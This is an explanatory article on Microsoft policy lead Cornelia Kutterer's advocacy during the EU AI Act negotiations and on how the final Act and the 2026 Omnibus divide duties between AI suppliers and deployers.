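# Cornelia Kutterer and Microsoft's advocacy during the EU AI Act negotiations

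## Kutterer's role at Microsoft and the making of the AI Act

Cornelia Kutterer is a German lawyer who worked on European public policy at Microsoft from 2008 to August 2023. In her last years there, she spoke for the company on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Between those dates, companies, governments and campaign groups disagreed about which uses of AI the law should regulate and which firm in a supply chain should be responsible for complying. From 2022 they also disagreed about large models that have no single use. Microsoft had a stake in these disputes because it sells its own AI systems and supplies the models and cloud services that other firms use to build theirs.

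### Kutterer's post and career

Before joining Microsoft, Kutterer advised Barbara Weiler, a member of the European Parliament, from 1997 to 1999, then worked in Brussels for the US law firm Cleary Gottlieb. From 2004 to 2008 she headed the legal department of BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The dates come from her CV, *Cornelia Kutterer* (2024), on the website of UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where she teaches.

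From March 2017 until she left Microsoft, Kutterer was its Senior Director, Responsible Tech & Competition. She led a team of ten and managed a budget of about €1 million. The team covered AI, competition, privacy, online content, health and human rights. She describes herself as the AI and privacy policy lead for Europe, which made her an obvious choice for a panel on the AI Act. According to the OECD's profile *Cornelia Kutterer*, she also belonged to the privacy subgroup of AETHER, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, and worked closely with the company's Office of Responsible AI.

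Kutterer's team at Microsoft covered a set of policy subjects, while Nanna-Louise Linde was responsible for all of the company's government affairs in the EU. Linde became vice president for European government affairs in 2022 and introduced herself that October in a company blog interview titled *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*.

Kutterer left Microsoft in August 2023, according to her CV. She was therefore still there when the Council and the Parliament each settled their positions on the Act, but had left by the time negotiators reached the final deal that December. She began a research fellowship at the University of Grenoble in June 2023, while still at Microsoft, so readers need to check which institution she was speaking for in any remark from that summer.

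Since then she has been managing director of the consultancy Considerati in Belgium, an adviser to the AI safety non-profit Safer.AI and an adjunct professor at UC Law SF. IAPP's *Cornelia Kutterer, AIGP* also lists her as an independent expert on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More recently she co-founded the AI start-up Scrydon, where she is chief legal officer, according to Lexxion's *Cornelia Kutterer, LL.M*.

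### The 2021 proposal

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, manufacturers must ensure that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The legislation states the requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. A product that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply.

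In the AI proposal, the provider takes the manufacturer's place. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, published after she left Microsoft, Kutterer (2024) called this a "top-down" approach that concentrates on the provider. An organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank or an employer, had fewer duties. The 2021 text called it the "user", and the final Act calls it the "deployer".

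How much a provider had to do depended on how dangerous the use was. This is the risk-based approach, and the proposal sorted AI into classes accordingly:

- banned uses, such as social scoring by public authorities
- high-risk systems, whose use brings the law's main duties into play
- systems with transparency duties only, such as chatbots that have to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine
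- everything else, which the proposal left largely unregulated.

A system could be high-risk either because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, or because its use appeared on a list of sensitive uses in an annex. *AI Act*, the European Commission's current guide to the law, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first kind, and CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of the second. Before selling such a system, the provider would have to set up a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system was adequately accurate and secure.

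A system's risk class depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer who buys the software is the deployer. Nearly the same code, sold for ranking holiday photographs, would bring none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

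This works well enough when one firm makes a tool for one job, but less well further back in the value chain, the series of firms between the making of a model or component and its use on people. Suppose the recruitment firm had built its product on a language model rented from a larger company. The 2021 text would have required little of the larger company. Under a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users. Kutterer attributed these limited requirements to the technology of the time: the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images, and assumed that the provider of a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

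General-purpose AI (GPAI) does not fit that assumption. It can do many different tasks and has no single intended purpose, so a law that sorts systems by purpose has no obvious place for it. Researchers at Stanford University coined a closely related term, "foundation model", in 2021 for a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead.

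In the impact assessment for its proposal, the Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. Kutterer read the figure as an answer to critics who feared overregulation of a young market. It is only a partial answer, because the share of applications is a poor measure of how much money or how many people are involved. A few widely used hiring or credit systems can affect millions of people. The estimate also applies only to the Commission's original list of high-risk uses, which the Parliament and the Council were free to change.

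### From proposal to law

The Council, where the ministers of the member states sit, and the directly elected Parliament both had to agree on the text. Each first adopts its own position. Their representatives then work out a common version with the Commission in closed negotiations called the trilogue.

The Council presidency rotates among governments every six months, and the government holding it drafts the compromises. Slovenia reported on its progress in November 2021, with a text that left out general-purpose AI. France restored it under a separate title in a consolidated version of June 2022. The Council adopted its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

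The Parliament was slower, and in Kutterer's view the delay gave its members time to take account of the new models. They adopted their position on 14 June 2023, and it included duties aimed directly at foundation models. The trilogue ended under the Spanish presidency with a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Whether to regulate the makers of foundation models was, according to Kutterer, among "the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" of those talks. The agreement added a category for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

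The EU published the final text of the AI Act on 12 July 2024. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since.

### What applies in December 2026

The stages have changed since 2024 because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main high-risk duties would have begun less than a week later. The Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) points out, but moved the dates of particular provisions. The table follows the October 2026 version of *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European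 Parliament's research service.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, added by the Omnibus; marking of AI-generated output by older systems |
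| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The AI Act's newest ban covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). On the same day, a grace period ended for generative systems that were on the market before August. Their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to do so at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7%.

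The postponement of the high-risk rules has a lot to do with the product-safety model. Providers need standards to follow if they want the presumption of compliance, and the standards were not ready. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. As of October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and European Parliament Research described the rest as still under development. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to the code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption.

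Critics fault the current regime for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objected that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real", a way of buying time. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, complained instead about weak enforcement. His remarks appear in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, which also reports a *New York Times* finding that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of enforcement since August, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

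Only some of the rules that Kutterer took part in debating apply so far. Those on general-purpose models have applied for more than a year. The high-risk duties, which were central to the arguments about scope and suppliers, do not yet bind anyone, so nobody can check either side's predictions about the duties' costs and benefits against experience.

### The statements that survive

Much lobbying happens in meetings and emails that outsiders never see, so they have to piece together what Microsoft asked for from what its people said or published publicly. How strong that evidence is depends on the kind of statement and the claim it is used to support.

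Kutterer's remarks on conference panels are the most direct evidence of what she herself argued while at Microsoft. But they tend to survive in summaries by reporters or organisers, which may change her wording or omit conditions she attached. Panellists also mostly answer the moderator's questions, so her silence on a subject at one event is weak evidence of her position on it.

Posts on Microsoft's own website are better evidence of the company's position, because the company chose to publish them. But the author is often another executive, and the content can be very general. In the October 2022 interview, two months before the Council adopted its position, Linde called for regulation with guardrails that protect people's rights, and said that fast innovation makes it hard to write laws that are both effective and "future proofed". She did not mention the AI Act or ask for any changes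 to it.

Letters from trade associations pose a different difficulty because an association writes for many companies at once. Its letter shows what the members could accept together, and Microsoft's membership does not prove that Microsoft wanted every sentence. Kutterer knew trade associations well. According to her CV, she was vice-president of the industry association EDiMA from 2009 to 2011, and in the same years she chaired working groups on privacy and security at two others, DigitalEurope and TechAmerica. Those posts ended ten years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and they are not evidence that she was involved in any association's letter about it.

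Kutterer wrote her January 2024 paper as a researcher in Grenoble, five months after leaving Microsoft, so it cannot be treated as a request by the company. It is useful for the history and structure of the law because she had followed the legislation from inside the industry. Its description of the Act is limited, however, because no official text of the December agreement was available yet. She worked from a compromise draft that the news outlet Contexte had leaked, and she labelled the article a beta version.

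## Regulating uses of AI according to their risk

On 31 May 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Kutterer discussed it on an online panel at the AI Summit of the news outlet POLITICO. The other speakers were Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry; Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the Parliament who chaired its special committee on AI; and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation. The account of the event comes from Microsoft's own blog post, *Will the EU’s planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?*, which quotes some of Kutterer's remarks and paraphrases others.

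### Restricting uses, not development

Sioli told the panel that the Commission was regulating the use of AI systems, not the technology itself. Kutterer, Microsoft's representative, agreed with this approach. According to the blog's paraphrase, she wanted the law to define high-risk uses clearly and restrict them, without restricting the development of the technology. She said that the Commission had done "a great job" of working out which uses are high-risk and which to ban.

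Microsoft took this position before the Commission had proposed the Act. In June 2020, Casper Klynge's *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* summarised the company's response to a Commission white paper on AI. Klynge welcomed a framework for high-risk AI and wrote that, at least for high-risk uses, the law should require developers to disclose the limitations and risks of their systems if they did not do so voluntarily. He also asked for different rules for risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights. The Commission instead applied one set of requirements to both, so software for sorting CVs has to meet the same general ones as a surgical robot. Some of Microsoft's later objections stem from that choice.

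The final Act largely keeps the distinction between use and development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition was the hardest case for a law about uses. The 2021 proposal banned the police, with listed exceptions, from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. These systems recognise people from a distance as a camera films them.

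Kutterer said that Microsoft had called for regulation of facial recognition since 2018 and generally supported the Commission's approach. She left the exceptions and safeguards to the legislators, but said that further transparency duties for the police would improve the proposal. The blog does not record what she thought the police should disclose, or to whom.

Leufer thought the exceptions "far too broad". More fundamentally, he objected that the draft gave police forces complete freedom to buy the technology and install the cameras, which he compared to "just regulating when the switch can be turned on and off". Once a city has the equipment, only the legal conditions for switching it on protect the public, and a later government can loosen them. This problem is hard to solve with a law that regulates only how the technology is used. Tudorache expected a long argument in the Parliament,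 where some political groups had been asking for a total ban in public spaces.

Leufer also criticised the draft's definition of biometric categorisation, which described it as sorting people by their biometric data into categories such as hair colour, tattoos, ethnic origin or political orientation. He called this "a crazy definition", because a machine can detect someone's hair colour but not how they vote. By listing the two together, the draft treated inferring political orientation from biometric data, which is pseudoscience, as an ordinary technical function.

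The law moved closer to his position on that point. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text no longer contains the list. The final Act also bans biometric categorisation that infers traits such as political orientation, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) finds that the Act contains more bans than the Commission proposed, and names Access Now among the groups that played an important part in safeguarding rights.

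The final law keeps the exceptions for real-time identification, with conditions. The provision, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, requires a police force to assess the impact on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database before using it, though in urgent cases it may begin use before registering. The ban still covers only the use of such systems, so Leufer's complaint about buying and installing them also applies to the final law.

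### Prescriptive rules and rules with a stated aim

Microsoft was less happy with the duties the Commission proposed for high-risk systems. *A Balancing Act*, a blog post Microsoft published six months after the proposal, supports the Act's "vision and direction" but warns that "a too prescriptive approach" could hold back AI in Europe. The post carries the company's byline, so its wording cannot be attributed to Kutterer.

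Microsoft accepted that a single set of requirements could cover all high-risk AI. But it objected that many of the draft requirements were prescriptive or written for particular scenarios, so they would work for some systems but not others. It asked instead for requirements based on outcomes and processes. The post gives no example of a rewritten requirement and refers readers to Microsoft's full response to the Commission's consultation.

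For a hiring system, for example, a prescriptive rule might require the provider to use error-free training data. A rule about outcomes would require that the system not reject women more often than equally qualified men. A rule about process would require the provider to test for such a disparity, record the results and correct any disparity it finds.

Rules of the second and third kind suit a technology that changes quickly, but they leave the firm to work out what is good enough. Firms facing a general requirement still wanted to be told how to meet it, and the AI Act leaves much of that detail to European standards, which are overdue. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late standards in its recitals as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

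### Microsoft's internal standard

In December 2021, Kutterer described how such rules worked inside Microsoft. She was speaking at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, on a panel about human rights impact assessments (studies of how a system may affect people's rights). The setting was friendly, as Microsoft had organised the panel and the moderator introduced her as a mentor. The record, IGF's *Human Rights Impact Assessments throughout AI lifecycle* (2021), is an uncorrected transcript from live captions, so its exact wording is unreliable.

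According to Kutterer, Microsoft had turned its principles for responsible AI into requirements for its engineering groups, with specific goals for each principle and processes for reaching them. For fairness, for example, teams had to consider whether a product worked equally well for different demographic groups, how it affected the allocation of resources and opportunities, and how to minimise stereotyping. For transparency, the company gave customers notes on what a system could and could not do. All employees had to take training in responsible AI, and each part of the company had one person who made sure teams understood and implemented the requirements.

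The standard applied to all AI systems, and it included an impact assessment. Teams had to ask why they were building the system, whom it would serve and who might be worse off because of it. Kutterer pointed out that this was broader than an assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concentrates on the people whose data an organisation processes. Three kinds of "sensitive use" then went to a special group for further review:

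- uses that may seriously affect someone's life, such as decisions on loans, social benefits or education
- uses that may cause harm, physical harm in particular
- uses that may threaten human rights, such as some applications of facial recognition.

The reviewers decided what the team had to do to reduce the risk. Microsoft assessed each system first to find the risky ones, whereas the Commission had decided in advance which uses were high-risk. Kristian Bartholin of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had just described a plan for its AI treaty in which every system would get a short initial review and some would get a full assessment. Kutterer said Microsoft's process seemed to match this plan.

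She also said that the company's practice would ideally align with what the law might one day require. Microsoft had an obvious interest in that, since a law modelled on its own standard would require few new procedures. Her description is the company's own account, and she gave no figures for how many products the reviewers had changed or stopped. Vanja Skoric, who represented non-governmental organisations in the Council of Europe's work on AI, said from the floor that companies must publish the findings of their assessments in some form, or nobody outside can contest them. She wanted external oversight to increase with the risk.

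### "Error-free data"

Kutterer gave "error-free data" as her example of a requirement without a stated aim. The 2021 proposal required the data sets behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". She believed this was meant to make systems less biased and prevent discrimination, but complained that the text "doesn't really say so".

The missing aim matters because accurate data can still produce a discriminatory system. If a firm mostly hired men for twenty years, a system trained on an accurate record of its decisions will favor men. But a few wrong entries among millions may hurt nobody. A provider who reads the rule literally could spend a great deal on correcting such entries and miss the discrimination.

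To fix this, she proposed writing down which requirements serve accountability, which serve transparency, and so on. She also wanted the Act to be more specific about the rights it protects, and pointed to existing EU directives on non-discrimination and gender equality. Bartholin suggested that the Act was vague about rights because its legal basis lies in the rules on the EU's internal market, not in the treaty provisions on fundamental rights.

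BSA, a software trade association, shared Kutterer's dislike of the wording and had objected to it in August 2021. The final Article 10 is softer. It requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's intended purpose. The purpose she had guessed at is now explicit as well. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

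### Small firms

At the POLITICO panel, Kutterer also worried about small and medium-sized firms. She suggested that having to certify compliance and give assurances that a system would be used lawfully could hinder innovation. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology trade association, likewise expected smaller software providers to struggle with the product-safety approach.

By December Kutterer sounded less worried. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, argued that small firms can do a lot of damage, and that a start-up cannot open a chemical plant if it can't afford the expertise to protect its neighbours. Kutterer agreed, and gave the example of small medical companies, whose products go through stringent checks before they reach the market. Leufer went further on impact assessments, saying that an organisation should not use a high-risk system if it has not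 considered what the system is for and whose rights it affects.

The 2026 Omnibus has since made compliance somewhat easier for small firms without exempting them. The original Act let the very smallest providers meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way, and the Omnibus extends this to small and medium-sized firms.

### Impact assessments and a register of uses

Before the December panel, Access Now and 115 other organisations had signed a joint statement calling for amendments to the Act. Leufer's main demand at the panel was that every deployer of a high-risk system should assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. He reasoned that a provider cannot foresee all the effects of a system, because they depend on where and how somebody uses it. Facial recognition at the door of a venue, for example, may have very different effects in different neighbourhoods. He thought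 the provider should still make its own checks, but the deployer should add to them.

He did not think the GDPR's existing assessments were enough, because they apply only where an organisation processes personal data, and he had seen companies capture and analyse images of faces and claim to collect only anonymous data. He also wanted deployers to identify the people a system would affect. The proposal gave those people no rights, and identifying them was a first step towards giving them a way to seek redress.

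An unpublished assessment does little for the public, so Leufer linked this demand to a call for a register of uses. The proposal already provided for an EU database of high-risk systems on the market, but he found it arbitrary to list the systems on sale and not where organisations were using them. Campaigners had to rely on investigative journalism and lawsuits to find that out. The register would also help public bodies learn from each other's successes.

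Leufer did not regard any of this as a "silver bullet". If a school used facial analysis to decide whom to admit, he said, no assessment could repair the harm, and the law should ban the system. But the draft, he said, had no criteria for deciding when a risk was unacceptable. (The transcript has "acceptable", evidently a slip, since he was discussing the list of bans.) Legislators had also allowed updates to the list of high-risk uses but not to the list of bans. He wanted explicit criteria and a way to move a system into a higher class if an investigation showed that it was more dangerous than expected. Skoric added that no EU institution had explained how it chose the high-risk uses. Kutterer had praised the resulting classification in May without asking how it was made.

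Kutterer and Leufer were much closer on transparency. In May, when she mentioned the "gazillions" of possible uses of "foundational" systems, Kutterer also said that citizens had no comprehensive way to see when AI systems were in use, and that such transparency would probably help them most in protecting their rights. In December she again called for transparency towards the people affected when a deployer uses a system, and for redress to be considered. These points make up most of the argument for Leufer's register, but neither record shows her endorsing the register itself or a legal duty on every deployer to assess fundamental rights.

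The final Act contains both of Leufer's instruments in a narrower form. The duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit and insurance. A private employer that uses CV-sorting software is exempt, although recruitment is a high-risk use. The organisations covered must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national supervisory authority.

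The register has a similar limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers must register their high-risk systems, but only public authorities, EU institutions and those acting for them must register their use of such systems. Other deployers may do so voluntarily, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. Most of the database is open to the public, but entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The register therefore falls short of Leufer's hope of finding out where risky systems are in use, and gives the public less police transparency than Kutterer had wanted.

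The Act still bans a fixed list of uses. It requires regular reviews of the list, but adding a ban takes new legislation, as with the 2026 ban on sexual images. The legislators justified that ban by citing the severe risk to victims' rights and the spread of the technology, but they did not adopt a general test of unacceptable risk like the one Leufer had asked for.

The Omnibus also shortened the information that providers must register when they conclude that a system on a sensitive list is not high-risk, though they must still register the system. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups with contributions from Access Now, called the whole amending law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". The general duty to assess fundamental rights is among those postponed to December 2027, under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's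 *Article 113*. The registration duty is in a part of the Act that the postponement does not mention, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so deployers have little to register before then.

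## Which duties fall on suppliers and which on their customers

Leufer and Microsoft both wanted the law to require more of organisations that use AI systems. Leufer argued that a system's effects depend on where and how it is used. Microsoft said that its customers choose what to use its services for, often without its knowledge. They disagreed more about which duties should stay with the supplier.

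### Microsoft's argument

Microsoft made its case in *A Balancing Act*, the unsigned blog post from October 2021, with the example of a restaurant. The restaurant might use a text-analysis service to find positive feedback in customer reviews, which is fairly harmless. It could then use the same service, unchanged, to shortlist job applicants by searching their CVs for key words, and that could affect people's fundamental rights.

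Microsoft added that suppliers often cannot see how customers build such a service into their own systems. A cloud company that receives text and returns an analysis may never learn whether the text was a review or a CV. Microsoft therefore asked legislators to consider which firm is best suited to meet each obligation. It said accountability should lie with those "closest to the potentially impacted citizens", particularly for the uses on the Act's high-risk list.

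The restaurant, which is closest to the applicants, can easily tell them about the software and have somebody check the rejections. But it would struggle to find out why the service reads some people's CVs less accurately than others', because it did not build the service and cannot examine how it works.

Microsoft asked for three changes to the proposal, one of which was to add the role of "deployer", responsible for putting an AI system into practice. The proposal already had a "user" role, but with few duties. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) lists these as following the instructions, keeping records, watching for serious incidents and malfunctions, and making sure that any input data under the user's control is relevant.

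Microsoft also wanted to move the reference to "technology suppliers" from Recital 60 into the articles. The recital encouraged suppliers to cooperate, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties by themselves. Moving the reference could have required companies like Microsoft to cooperate, or limited their duties to cooperation. The post doesn't specify which duties suppliers would have.

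Microsoft's remaining request concerned post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing information about how a system performs after it goes on sale. The proposal gave this job to the provider. Microsoft argued that the risks of AI depend on how people use it as well as on the technology, so the duty should fall as close to the use as possible. This argument has some merit, since a restaurant that uses hiring software will notice if it keeps rejecting good cooks. But the restaurant sees only its own applicants, and a supplier that hears from hundreds of customers may spot a pattern that no single customer could.

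Microsoft wrote that suppliers are accountable for developing their systems responsibly, "including testing, providing transparency, and adopting governance procedures". It did not specify which of these should be legal obligations or who would check that suppliers had met them.

### The restaurant under three sets of rules

Neither firm would have high-risk duties for scanning reviews under any version of the rules, because that use is not on the high-risk list. Scanning CVs is on the list, but the supplier might have sold the service for general text analysis and never mentioned recruitment.

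Under the 2021 proposal, the supplier would not have been the provider of a high-risk system, because it had not specified a high-risk purpose. Under Article 28, a user who changed a system's intended purpose became a provider. The restaurant would therefore probably have had all of a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the requirements). Recital 60 would have encouraged the supplier to help.

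The "probably" is needed because the draft had a gap. Engler and Renda wrote that Article 28, read strictly, might not have covered a firm that took a system that was not high-risk, gave it a high-risk purpose and put it back on the market. They were discussing resale and doubted that the Commission intended the gap, but the same uncertainty about Article 28's coverage applies to the restaurant. If the supplier had advertised the service for recruitment, it would clearly have owed the provider's duties, and the restaurant only the user's.

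Microsoft did not say how the duties would be divided in its example, though its requests imply a division. The restaurant, as deployer, would have to protect the applicants and monitor how the software performs. The supplier would test the service, explain what it can and cannot do, and have internal governance procedures. It is unclear who would carry out the conformity assessment.

The final Act closes the gap in Article 28. A firm that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) describes nearly the same case, in which a company's HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening. The company immediately becomes a provider, even if somebody checks the results by hand and the rest of the process uses no AI. The restaurant would likewise be a provider,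 and would also have a deployer's duties.

As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the supplier, as the initial provider, must still cooperate with the firm that changed the purpose so that this firm can comply. Under the 2024 text, however, a supplier did not have to hand over the documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the supplier's terms could leave the restaurant with all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

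In this example, the final Act puts at least as much on the customer as Microsoft had asked for.

### Kutterer on Microsoft's changing roles

Kutterer discussed the subject at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) panel in December 2021, two months after the blog post. According to the IGF's published captions, she said that Microsoft had been "a little bit struggling" to see which role it held under the Act. Sometimes it supplied a component for someone else's system, and very often it created a system together with a customer. It also had general-purpose systems that customers might fine-tune, meaning train further on their own data, for specific uses.

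Kutterer thought the Council's first compromise text, from the Slovenian presidency, still left the division of duties unclear, because a firm's role could change depending on what the deployer did. The text stated that anyone who changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. Kutterer pointed out that a user who becomes the provider this way "will not always have all of the technology" and still needs documentation from firms further up the supply chain.

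She proposed working backwards from the end of the chain. The law would first set obligations there, closest to the people affected, and then make sure that deployers use components that allow them to meet those obligations. She described what happens upstream more specifically than the blog post does, and she conceded that a supplier's responsibility does not end when a customer takes over the role of provider.

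It would work best for customers with some bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to buy a model without proper documentation, whereas a restaurant has to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when those users have no practical control. The paper finds that the Act reduces some imbalances of power along the value chain but that significant ones remain.

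### Adding duties or moving them

Leufer, on the same panel, agreed with Microsoft that deployers should have more duties, such as the rights impact assessments he had called for. But he wanted these in addition to the provider's duties, because the provider chooses the training data and makes the design decisions, and both affect people further down the chain.

He also mentioned Article 64 of the proposal, which gave bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to the documents from the provider's conformity assessment. If those documents were not enough to investigate a possible harm, the bodies could have the system tested. An investigator would have much less information if the only documents came from a deployer that had never had access to the system's internals.

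Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Andrea Renda of CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, examined the question more systematically. They described seven ways in which firms make and sell AI, and asked who would be the provider in each if the use was high-risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, helped fund their study.

| Arrangement | Example | Provider under the 2021 proposal |
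|---|---|---|
| One firm builds and uses the system | Allocating tasks to warehouse staff | That firm |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | Fraud detection inside a bank's software | The client |
| A firm sells access to a finished system | Facial recognition | The seller |
| A vendor sells software that trains a model on the customer's data | Setting US college tuition prices | Probably the vendor, possibly the customer |
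| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning in use | Robotic arms | The vendor, unless the customer's data change the system substantially |
| One developer trains a model and another fine-tunes it | A general chatbot retrained on insurance information | The second developer, if only its use is high-risk; otherwise the first and perhaps both |
| A developer combines several systems | Software that watches students during exams | The developer that combines them |

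Microsoft's claim that suppliers cannot see how their systems are used is plausible when a customer fine-tunes a general model or rents access to one, but a contractor building fraud detection for a bank knows what the system is for. Yet the proposal gave the contractor none of a provider's duties, and Engler and Renda warned that firms might avoid the Act by offering contract work instead of selling software. The bank would then be responsible for a system it had not developed and might not fully understand.

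Giving the whole job to one firm is harder with the tuition software, because the vendor never sees the colleges' data and the colleges have little access to the code the vendor controls. Neither can carry out a complete conformity assessment alone, so they have to do it together.

Engler and Renda borrowed a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to identify and reduce a risk. This is close to Microsoft's idea that each obligation should fall on the firm best suited to it. But Engler and Renda asked separately where in the chain a risk is easiest to detect and who can best act on it, and found that the answers may differ between arrangements. A developer may understand its model but know nothing about its use, while the deployer may know the use but not the model. They concluded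 that the firms must share information and that the law should divide the duties between them.

Their recommendations were less favorable to a company that sells models through the cloud. They wanted the Act to discourage the use of general-purpose models in high-risk systems through an API, an interface that lets customers send data to a model and get results back without examining the model itself, because firms would otherwise be selling systems they could not fully observe or control. They also supported a draft report from two Parliament committees that would give users more duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee a system and informing people affected by its decisions. Like Leufer, they wanted to add duties for users without removing those of suppliers.

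How much a supplier can see or control also depends partly on its own choices. Engler and Renda point out that a firm offering a model through an API can cut off some of its users, while a developer that has published its model openly cannot. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists ways the law could use such control, such as requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of computing power or to refuse access to customers whose earlier modifications broke the rules. These measures would burden customers with harmless purposes, but they weaken the argument that a supplier's lack of knowledge settles who should bear the duties.

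### What the final Act settled

The Act now contains a binding version of what Recital 60 only encouraged. Under Article 25(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, the successor to Recital 60, explains that such suppliers may be involved in training, testing or integrating a model. The written-agreement requirement is close in substance to Microsoft's request, but this does not show that the request caused the change.

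Legislators returned to these duties during the talks on the 2026 Omnibus. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. This was a negotiating position, not the final law. The version of the provision in *Article 25 responsibilities along the AI value chain* lists an "AI model" among what a third party may supply, but Mishcon de Reya's version does not.

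Microsoft also got the word "deployer", which others had wanted too. Leufer called the term "user" confusing because it sounds like the person at the receiving end, and Engler and Renda thought "deployer" was more accurate. Deployers' duties have also grown. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, lists human oversight, staff training, monitoring, keeping logs for at least six months, and suspending use if the system poses a risk.

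Microsoft got less of what it wanted on post-market monitoring. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, lists monitoring and serious-incident reporting among the Act's core obligations (Articles 72 and 73). The provider keeps the main duty to monitor, and the deployer monitors the system in its own operations. The main duty moves to the customer only if the customer becomes the provider, as the restaurant would.

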